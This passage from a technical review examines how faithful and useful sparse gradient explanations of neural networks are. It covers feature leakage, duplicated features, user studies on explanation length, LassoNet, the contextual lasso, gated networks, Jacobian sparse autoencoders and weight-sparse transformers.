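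Gradients can also be large for inputs that make no difference to the prediction. Shah and colleagues tested for this with a method called DiffROAR. They keep the 10% of pixels with the largest gradient entries in each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the result. They do the same with the 10% of pixels that have the smallest entries, subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's, and repeat the process for other percentages. A positive difference means that the gradient ranks informative pixels above uninformative ones, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

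The results were poor for ordinary networks. The difference was positive for simple networks on photographs of house numbers and about zero on Fashion-MNIST. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was negative whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones. Adversarially trained networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and larger perturbations in training gave larger differences. For three other architectures on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the pixels kept, the difference was about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

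DiffROAR trains new networks because images with most of their pixels missing are unlike anything the original network was trained on. It therefore measures how much information the chosen pixels carry, which may differ from the information the original network used. Srinivas and Fleuret found that one network's gradients can explain a second network better than the second network's own gradients do, which is a reason to distinguish the information in the pixels from the information a network uses.

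Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they know which pixels matter. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a 0 or a 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks were large on both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only on the digit block.

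Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In an image with the digit at the top, the network does not need the bottom block, but it must still be sensitive to digits there because other images have them. If strokes of a digit began to appear at the bottom, the output would change. The gradient correctly measures this sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of the inputs that decided this prediction. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and covering small squares of the image all showed the same leakage. Adversarially trained networks showed almost none.

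They also studied a simplified version of the task, which networks with one hidden layer can solve. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are zero. They proved that, for very wide networks, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large on all five numbers that can carry the label and zero on the other five. Ordinary training produced this pattern in practice. Training against input changes of up to 0.35 produced gradients that were large only on the number carrying the label in each example.

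Shah and colleagues' networks had no L1 penalty, but this task also shows what to expect from one. The table compares three models that all give log-odds of +4 or −4 on every example but differ in how the log-odds change as one of the five numbers moves away from zero.

| Response to each of the five numbers | Gradient on the number carrying the label | Gradient on each of the other four | L1 norm |
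|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| None up to 0.35, then a steady rise | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| None up to 0.35, full from 0.65 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the second model than for the first, so it should reduce leakage, and the gradient would then identify the right input. But the penalty is lowest for the third model, whose gradient doesn't identify any input. A moderate penalty could therefore make the gradient more faithful, while a strong one could make it less faithful. The outcome would depend on how easily the network can represent the third model's response.

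Sparsity may not explain why the adversarially trained networks did better, either. Shah and colleagues found positive DiffROAR scores whether they trained with an L2 or an L∞ bound on the perturbation. But in Lunk and colleagues' experiments, training with an L2 bound did not make gradients sparser.

### Duplicated features

A gradient can describe the model accurately and still mislead people about the data. Suppose a hospital's table records the same lactate result in two columns under different names. If a model's log-odds rise by 4 per unit of lactate, its weights on those columns could be (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4). The L1 penalty is the same for all three, but it rules out combinations such as (6, −2), whose norm is 8.

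If training ends at (4, 0), the explanation lists the first column and omits the second. This is accurate for the model, because removing the second column would not change its output. But a clinician might conclude that the second measurement is unrelated to mortality, when it is exactly as informative as the first. Another training run could end at (0, 4) and lead to the opposite conclusion.

The same thing can happen with rules that share no features. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* describes two equally good rules for classifying the toy coloured images mentioned earlier. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours; in the other class, neither is true. Ordinary networks learned the corner rule at every random restart. LIME and the gradients both correctly identified the corners,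 but neither showed that the top-middle pixels would have worked just as well.

Copies also make any cut-off unreliable, because weights that are small on each copy can add up to a large total. Heo and colleagues derive an example for linear regression, with D irrelevant features that each equal the target exactly and one relevant feature that equals the target plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives each of them a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). With D = 980 and K = 20, the weights are 0.001 and 0.02. Each irrelevant weight is a twentieth of the largest, so D_eff is 1 and the explanation lists only the relevant feature, even though the irrelevant features together carry 98% of the weight.

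The L1 norm of these weights is 1, the same as if the model used a single feature, so gradient LASSO would penalize the two cases equally. The error comes from judging the features one at a time, because changing any one of the 980 hardly affects the prediction even though changing them all overturns it. Saturation plays no part, since the gradient is exact over any distance.

### A check for a penalised network

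A user who has a trained network and some held-out examples can test whether the features missing from its explanations really are unused.

1. For each example, find the features whose gradient entries are below a tenth of the largest, the cut-off in D_eff.
2. Replace the values of all these features at once with the values from another example, chosen at random, and record how much the predicted probability changes.
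3. Do the same with an equal number of features chosen at random.
4. Repeat both steps with smaller batches of features.

Replacing the features together detects copies that share a weight. Taking the replacement values from one real example preserves the relations among those features and avoids impossible values, such as an average of 0.4 for a feature that is always 0 or 1. The kept and replaced features may still be inconsistent with each other, so a change in the prediction can partly reflect an unrealistic input. Retraining, as in DiffROAR, would avoid that problem but would test a different network.

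Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the saturated model above are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. The check would show that the explanation is unfaithful, because it omits x₁. Replacing x₁ flips its sign half the time and changes the model's predicted probability by 0.48 on average. Replacing x₂, the only feature in the explanation, changes it by about 0.001.

The random comparison needs care when explanations are short. In the sepsis data, about 27 of the 47 features fall below the cut-off, and a random set of 27 would include about 11 or 12 of the 20 features above it. A large difference between the two sets would be good evidence that the low-gradient features matter less. In the newsgroup data, about 4,965 of the 5,000 words fall below the cut-off. A random set of that size would include nearly all of the 35 important words, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the whole post.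 Smaller batches give a fairer comparison, although they can miss an influence that many words share.

The design of the synthetic dataset in *The Neural LASSO* explains the result. Each of its six regions has its own pair of relevant features. Suppose the regions are equally common, their pairs do not overlap, and a network has learned the task perfectly, with large gradients only on the correct pair. Replacing the other 47 features also replaces the indicators of the region. One time in six, the region stays the same and so does the prediction. Otherwise a different pair of features decides the label, and the prediction changes half the time. The predicted class therefore changes in 42% of examples, not far below the 50% expected from replacing all 49 features. By this standard, a network that solved the task and had a D_eff of exactly 2 would fail.

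This problem may be less common in real data, since few tables have indicators that switch between entirely separate rules. The sepsis network's small first-layer weights on some inputs are encouraging, but Ross and colleagues' results do not show how much its prediction depends on the features below the cut-off. The closest result is Heo and colleagues' test on leaves, where the network had a squared penalty on the pixels that they later replaced. Checking the sepsis network would require only the original model, the gradients used for D_eff, and a few thousand extra predictions.

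## Studies with people: whether shorter explanations help

The case for gradient LASSO assumes that people do better with explanations that name fewer inputs, and many researchers share this assumption. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists conciseness among the most common proxies for interpretability, but adds that only tests with people can measure interpretability itself.

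Shorter explanations could help people in at least three ways. They could help people simulate the model, which means predicting its output for a new input. They could also help people follow the model's advice when, and only when, it is better than their own judgement, or catch the model's mistakes. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a person who knows exactly how a model prices apartments may still accept a price that is far too high.

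### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined all three outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Most participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed for every apartment but one. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the experimenters presented the model.

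The two-feature model predicts a price of $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts $1,015,000.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for ten ordinary apartments. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed best. Judging from the test statistic, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even worse than people who saw none. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern.

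The table gives p-values for the effect of the number of features, averaged over participants who saw the coefficients and those who did not. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the number of features had no effect.

| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in simulating the model | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | not measured |
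| Distance from the model's advice, ordinary apartments | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Distance from the model's advice, apartment with a clear pricing mistake | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

People may simulate the two-feature model better partly because it uses the same two features every time. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen this model's coefficients gave estimates close to its predictions before they saw those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. Gradient LASSO can select different features for each example, so a reader may have no single rule to learn. The experiments therefore support global sparsity more directly than the local sparsity that gradient LASSO encourages.

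### Following advice

On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own, so a presentation that encouraged participants to follow the model more closely would have helped. The number of features had no significant effect on how closely they followed it, and there was no sign that the number of features mattered more when participants could see the coefficients.

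The third experiment also measured "weight of advice", which is how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients and people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

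People's reported trust did not match their behavior. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that people who saw all eight coefficients strayed further from the model's advice and made larger pricing errors than the other groups. This is some evidence that a long explanation can hurt, but it doesn't show that a short one is better than none.

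People can follow a model more closely without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase came on trials where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Catching mistakes

To see whether people would catch a model's mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than it predicts for the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who did not. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about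 the model, and the difference disappeared.

The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, with 800 people. Those who saw its coefficients again stayed closer to its inflated prices, but the difference was not significant when a warning pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that details of the model distract people from those of the apartment. If so, even a two-feature explanation is long enough to distract. The formula may also have made the price seem justified by showing exactly how much each bathroom adds.

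The evidence on the number of features is less clear. The number of features had a significant effect on responses to the inflated price in the second and third experiments (see table), but these tests do not show the direction of the effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not consider the effect strong, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment.

The experimenters had found the flaw themselves by reading the coefficients, which showed that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly. They chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez hope that a domain expert will use gradient LASSO in much the same way, to find a general bias instead of a single bad prediction. But the experimenters had built the model, and its coefficients were the same for every apartment. A gradient describes a network only near one example, so an expert would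 have to notice the bias across many separate explanations.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and Doshi-Velez, who helped write *The Neural LASSO*, later tested which features of an explanation make it hard to use. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had used the rules to recommend food or medicine to aliens. Because the recipients were aliens, participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien with a fever and a rash needs antibiotics or vitamins.

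Participants answered three types of question. In simulation questions, they followed the rules to make a recommendation. In verification questions, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right.

The table shows how much each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly and to the rated difficulty (1 to 5). The ranges cover the food and medicine versions. A "new concept" is a named combination of inputs, such as "unwell" for "coughing or feverish".

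| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds | Extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.05 |
| One term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. After correction for the number of tests, new concepts had a significant effect on time in both versions. Lines and output terms had significant effects in only one version, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which one. Repetition had no significant effect in either version.

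Naming a concept did not help either. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of inputs each time than when the rules defined a name for it. The name shortened each line but added the step of looking up its definition.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer instead of making more mistakes. They expect a time limit would turn the delays into errors. Their selection of participants may also have hidden some errors, because they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited and excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions.

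The type of question affected speed and accuracy more than the length of the explanation did. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. A gradient might help with counterfactual questions because it directly describes the effect of changing an input, but the experiments used only rules.

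If each feature in a list added as much reading time as a line in a rule set, cutting the sepsis explanations from 35 features to 20 would save a reader 15 to 18 seconds. This is a rough guess because the rule sets had at most ten lines and people could skip to the relevant one. It also assumes that the features are equally familiar, but a doctor may find 20 familiar laboratory values easier to use than five that need explaining.

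### No single measure of simplicity

The three researchers who wrote *The Neural LASSO* also worked on *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), which judged models by people's performance instead of sparsity. The team trained many models that predicted about equally well, timed people as they simulated some of them, and used the results to choose which model to test next. The models were decision trees on three datasets and neural networks on a fourth. For the networks, people read a small decision tree that imitated the network near one example.

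They compared the results with four automatic measures of simplicity, including the number of features a model uses and the average number of steps through a tree. These measures often favoured different models. The measure that matched people's response times also tended to vary between datasets, so choosing the model with the fewest features would not always have found the one people could simulate fastest. The project's literature review cites a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

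How familiar the features in an explanation are may matter as much as how few there are. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) took understandability into account when choosing features, and a user study showed some changes in the rated quality of the explanations. Rossberg leaves the effect of the number of specialised terms to future interviews. One questionnaire item measures whether the explanation makes people believe that the model will be accurate for all reasonable inputs, but agreement shows only that they trust the model, not that their trust is justified.

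*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the largest share of their participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, and that people were most accurate with eight or fewer. Gradient LASSO's explanations averaged eight features or fewer only on the synthetic data, although concepts in images are not the same as features in a table.

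### Training a network to be easier to explain

The closest study to a test of gradient LASSO with people used a different penalty. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) introduces ExpO, which samples inputs around a training example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and penalises the linear model's error. This encourages the network's outputs to match its local explanation's predictions, even when an input changes by more than a tiny amount.

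The user study compared a network trained with ExpO to one trained in the ordinary way, both predicting house prices. Participants tried to raise the predicted price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and they saw a new explanation after each change. The researchers excluded six of the 60 participants because they seemed to click at random. The other 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's explanations and 15 had no preference.

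ExpO explanations can also be shorter. In one example, the penalty reduced the number of nonzero coefficients from 11 to 7. The study can't separate the effect of length from that of accuracy, but most people who preferred ExpO commented on whether the price changed as the explanation had predicted, which suggests that accuracy mattered more to them. On this task, a gradient that was near zero only at the current input would have misled them when they made a sizeable change.

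In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), however, people used heatmaps to predict how a model would classify time series, and more correct heatmaps did not necessarily improve their predictions. The results may differ from ExpO's because ExpO's participants could act on an explanation and immediately see whether it was right.

### The pilot study of gradient penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study with 11 people as part of their work on adversarial robustness. They altered images of digits until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label. Participants saw the altered images without the original labels and named the two digits they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely choose.

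The study compared an ordinary network, a network with a squared (L2) penalty on the uniform-guess gradient, and a network trained on another network's probabilities (distillation). In the table, "fooled" means that a person's first choice matched the network's wrong label. "Reasonable" means that the person considered this label plausible or could not recognise the image.

| Judgement | Ordinary network | L2 gradient penalty | Distilled network |
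|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: fooled | 2.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST: reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| House numbers: fooled | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| House numbers: reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% | 25.4% |

People found the penalised network's mistakes more reasonable than the ordinary network's, but neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for house numbers). The definition of "reasonable" also makes the result harder to interpret, because a network could score well if the altered images were unreadable. In written comments, participants described many of the penalised network's altered MNIST images as fairly convincing.

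Participants in the pilot judged altered images and never saw a gradient, so the study did not test whether people can read gradients. It also did not test an L1 penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez inspected the gradients themselves and thought the penalised ones made more sense, but said they could make no quantitative claims about this.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study in which people used L1-penalised gradients, and none from 2025 or 2026 that directly tested how the sparsity or length of an explanation affects people. The clinical reading of the sepsis gradients is not such a study, because the researchers judged selected plots themselves.

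A direct test could ask people to find a known bias in a network, such as reliance on the grey swatches in Decoy MNIST. One group would see gradients from an ordinary network and another would see them from a network trained with gradient LASSO. A third group should see only the largest entries of the ordinary network's gradients, cut to the same length as the penalised ones. If the third group found the bias as often as the gradient LASSO group, the benefit would come from showing people less, which requires no change to training.

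## Models sparse by construction, and sparse derivatives inside language models

Gradient LASSO makes derivatives small, but a small derivative only describes the effect of small changes to an input. Other researchers have built models with exact zeros, which remove some features from the formula completely. How much a zero guarantees depends on where it occurs in the model.

### One set of features for every example

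LASSO selects features only for linear models. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, extended it to neural networks by adding a linear function to an ordinary feedforward network g:

f(x) = θ·x + g(x)

The linear part is called a skip connection because it bypasses the hidden layers. It gives each feature j a single weight θ_j. Training minimises the loss plus λ‖θ‖₁, under the constraint that

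|W_jk| ≤ M|θ_j|

for every unit k in the first hidden layer, where W_jk is the weight from feature j to that unit. If θ_j is zero, all the feature's hidden weights must be zero too, so the feature has no way into the network. The constant M controls how nonlinear the model can be. Setting M to zero gives ordinary LASSO, and a very large M gives an unrestricted network.

Each training step moves the weights by gradient descent and then applies a version of soft-thresholding to each feature's weights together. Suppose there is one hidden unit, M and the threshold are both 1, and gradient descent leaves θ_j at 0.8. Ordinary soft-thresholding would set θ_j to zero. LassoNet sets both θ_j and the feature's hidden weight to zero if the hidden weight is 0.1, but sets both to 0.2 if the hidden weight is 0.6, because the feature's nonlinear effect is then large enough to keep it.

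LassoNet's training starts with all the features and gradually raises λ until none are left, which produces a series of models with fewer and fewer features. Starting with few features and adding more gave higher test errors. On a mouse protein dataset, about 35 proteins were enough for the best accuracy. On MNIST images, LassoNet could tell fives from sixes with high accuracy using 220 of the 784 pixels.

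A model that sets the influence of some features to exactly zero can still select the wrong features. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features of a Boston housing dataset. Test error was lowest when the model used 13 features, 12 of them real, so it had kept one column of noise and dropped one real feature.

The zero does guarantee that the model ignores the feature, for every example and every value. A feature the model uses therefore cannot be missed the way x₁ was in the saturated model, where its derivative was nearly zero at both of its values. But LassoNet cannot shorten the list of features for an individual example. Suppose the six pairs of relevant features in the synthetic task from *The Neural LASSO* do not overlap. A correct model then needs those 12 features and at least five of the six region indicators, so LassoNet would list 17 or more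 features for every example. Gradient LASSO lists about two per example, although it omits the indicators.

### A separate linear model for each context

Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, obtain exact zeros that vary from example to example. They divide the features into explanatory features x, which enter a linear model, and contextual features z, which determine that model's coefficients. For a two-class problem,

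log-odds = Σ_j x_j β_j(z)

where a neural network reads z and outputs the coefficients β(z). Training caps the average L1 norm of β(z) over the examples.

The gradient of these log-odds with respect to x is β(z). The contextual lasso therefore limits the same quantity as an L1 penalty on the log-odds gradient does, and like that penalty it favours neither local nor global sparsity. But its network outputs the gradient directly, so a final layer can soft-threshold it, which is impossible in an ordinary network.

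Suppose the network outputs the coefficients (3, 0.5) for one example and (1, −2) for another, and the cap on the average L1 norm is 1.5. The final layer finds the one threshold that meets the cap, here 1, and the coefficients become (2, 0) and (0, −1). Each example now uses a different single feature. After training, the threshold stays fixed, and any coefficient whose absolute value is at or below it becomes exactly zero.

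Thompson and colleagues illustrate the method with house prices in Beijing, using longitude and latitude as the context. The coefficient for having an elevator was zero throughout the inner city, where older buildings typically lack one. Being on a higher floor lowered the price there but mostly made no difference elsewhere. Renovation raised the price everywhere, but this is weak evidence that the model is sensible, because they had constrained the renovation and elevator coefficients to be non-negative. They report that this model predicted better than both ordinary LASSO and a deep neural network. Across their experiments, the contextual lasso could be sparser than ordinary LASSO without predicting worse than a deep network.

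If a coefficient is zero, its explanatory feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the context stays the same. This guarantee does not cover the contextual features, which influence the prediction through a network that is as hard to interpret as any other; moving a house to another district, for example, can change every coefficient.

The guarantee also requires the model to be linear in the explanatory features. If the region indicators in the synthetic task were the context, the label would depend on the product of two explanatory features, and the contextual lasso would do no better than guessing. On the sepsis data, the model could represent the change in sign of sodium's effect only if sodium were also a contextual feature, and then a zero coefficient at one sodium level would not guarantee anything about other levels.

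### When a gate reads the inputs it excludes

Gates can make a nonlinear network locally sparse without dividing the features into two groups. A gate network takes the whole input and outputs a 0 (closed) or a 1 (open) for each feature. A second network makes the prediction from the features multiplied by their gates, and training penalises the average number of open gates. A closed gate replaces the feature with zero, so the prediction network cannot use its value.

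However, the gate network has already read that value. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁x₂, as it is within one region of the synthetic task. A faithful explanation lists both features, so both gates must be open. But the gate network could compute the product itself, then open only the first gate if the product is positive and only the second if it is negative. The prediction network could then recover the label from which of its two inputs is nonzero.

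Every prediction would then be correct with only one gate open, so the penalty would be half that of the faithful explanation. When the explanation lists only x₁, reversing the sign of x₂ would still reverse the prediction. The input gradient would not show this dependence either, because the output changes only when a gate switches.

The penalty favours this solution, though training may not find it, especially if the gate network is too simple to compute the product. Replacing the unlisted features with values from another example would expose the problem. Making the gates depend only on contextual features, as the coefficients do in the contextual lasso, would prevent it for the explanatory features.

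| Method | What is zero or small | Changes that leave the prediction the same | What the list can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient LASSO | The derivative at one example | Very small changes to the feature | Features that matter only when they change more |
| LassoNet | All of a feature's weights into the network | Any change to the feature, at any example | Nothing that the model uses |
| Contextual lasso | The feature's coefficient in one context | Any change to the feature in that context | The contextual features |
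| Gated network | The feature's gate at one example | Any change that leaves all the gates as they are | Features that only the gate network uses |

A limited search found no direct comparison of LassoNet, the contextual lasso or a gated network with an L1 gradient penalty.

### Sparse derivatives between learned features

All of the methods above explain predictions in terms of raw inputs, which works poorly when individual inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, mean little on their own. Recent work on language models applies sparsity to features inside the network instead. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer represents every token as a vector of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express such a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called latents, often correspond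 to concepts that a person can name.

Even if the latents are easy to interpret, the connections between them may not be, because each latent after a layer can depend on many latents before it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, address this with an L1 penalty on derivatives. They train one SAE on the inputs to a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and another on its outputs. The entry J_ij of the Jacobian is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. Training minimises

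(error in reconstructing the inputs) + (error in reconstructing the outputs) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

where k is the number of latents that each SAE allows to be active for a token.

Unlike gradient LASSO, this training keeps the language model's own weights fixed, so the penalty can only change the features that describe what the MLP does. It cannot flatten the MLP at the training examples. Suppose a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Its Jacobian has four nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 4. With input features u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the same layer computes y₁ = √2u and y₂ = √2v, and its Jacobian has two nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 2.83.

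Rescaling the latents could also lower the penalty without simplifying anything, much as shrinking a classifier's logits can lower the gradient LASSO penalty. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each latent's dictionary vector to length 1 after every training step.

### Making the Jacobian affordable

The two SAEs typically have about 32,000 latents each, so the full Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. With k = 32, each token's Jacobian has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 nonzero entries, about a millionth of the full matrix.

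They also derive a formula for those entries that takes three matrix multiplications instead of a separate backward pass for each output. On their smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. The penalty therefore added about 9% to the time needed to train two ordinary SAEs.

The restriction to active latents has a drawback. The Jacobian leaves out what would happen if an absent concept appeared in the text.

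### How sparse and how faithful the Jacobian is

Farnik and colleagues tested language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their SAEs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs. With λ at about 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smallest, their SAEs reconstructed the activations only slightly worse than ordinary ones, and the latents' automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same. With λ above 1, reconstruction deteriorated, almost entirely in the output SAE.

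Among active latents, the Jacobian's entries become small but never exactly zero, as with gradient LASSO. Farnik and colleagues' main measure of sparsity uses a fixed threshold, so they also compared different norms of the Jacobian, including higher norms that depend mostly on the few largest entries. They concluded that the Jacobian had become slightly smaller overall, but that most of the change was real sparsity.

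Some of the strongest connections are easy to interpret. One joins an input latent and an output latent that both activate on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction.

They also tested whether the derivatives predict the effect of larger changes, a test that Ross and colleagues did not run for gradient LASSO. They lowered one active input latent by 1 (the median value was 2.5) and measured the change in an output latent. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the change was almost exactly the size the Jacobian entry predicted. The MLP is close to linear in terms of these latents, so in most cases a near-zero derivative indicates a near-zero effect.

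Most of the exceptions had a near-zero derivative but a large effect, because lowering the input latent switched the output latent off. If this happens for 2% of pairs, it affects about 20 of the 1,024 pairs for each token, which is not negligible if the Jacobian has only a few dozen large entries. The test also changed one latent at a time, so it could miss an influence that several latents share.

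As a control, Farnik and colleagues replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones and trained new SAEs. The Jacobians were much less sparse than for the trained model, and the penalty increased their sparsity by less. The control matters because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on random models as on trained ones. The sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the language model learned, although they call the finding preliminary.

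### A removal test for the connections

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested how many of the connections between latents a model needs. They kept only the most important connections and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Repeating this for different numbers of connections gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means that fewer connections are enough.

On a four-layer language model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs reduced the total area by 8.5% compared with ordinary SAEs. The area fell by 24.5% and 9.6% in the middle two layers but rose by 14% in the last. In the first layer it was about seven times as large, though still small in absolute terms. Fillingham and colleagues blame that increase on poor tuning. These gains are modest compared with the large reduction in Jacobian entries that Farnik and colleagues report, but the two studies used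 different models and measures.

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed a rival method, Staircase SAEs, which reuse latents from earlier layers. They reduced the area relative to the number of possible connections by about 60%. But reusing latents increases that number, and across feedforward blocks the absolute area was larger than for ordinary SAEs in three of the four layers.

Jacobian SAEs also have narrower uses. Farnik and colleagues applied them to one MLP at a time, and Fillingham and colleagues found that they could not train them effectively across whole transformer blocks. These blocks include attention, which passes information between tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes Jacobians across whole blocks but holds fixed the information that attention takes from earlier tokens, so these Jacobians cannot capture the effect of changing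 those tokens.

A sparse description may not require a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also build sparsity into the language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zero weight removes the direct connection between two parts of the network, whatever the input, although one part can still influence the other through a third.

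They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it to a given standard. A circuit is a set of nodes, which are individual neurons and similarly small components, and the connections between them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

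The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward to predict the closing mark.

These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With a fixed number of weights, a sparser model predicts worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits. But Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think the approach is unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models.

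They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

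### Testing whether a circuit is the one in use

A small circuit that can do a task may not be how the model does it. When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation, the circuit could still do the task. Performance fell sharply when they instead fixed the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

Both tests are necessary because a model may have two separate ways to reach the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly on average. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, however, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other parts of the model supported the same word.

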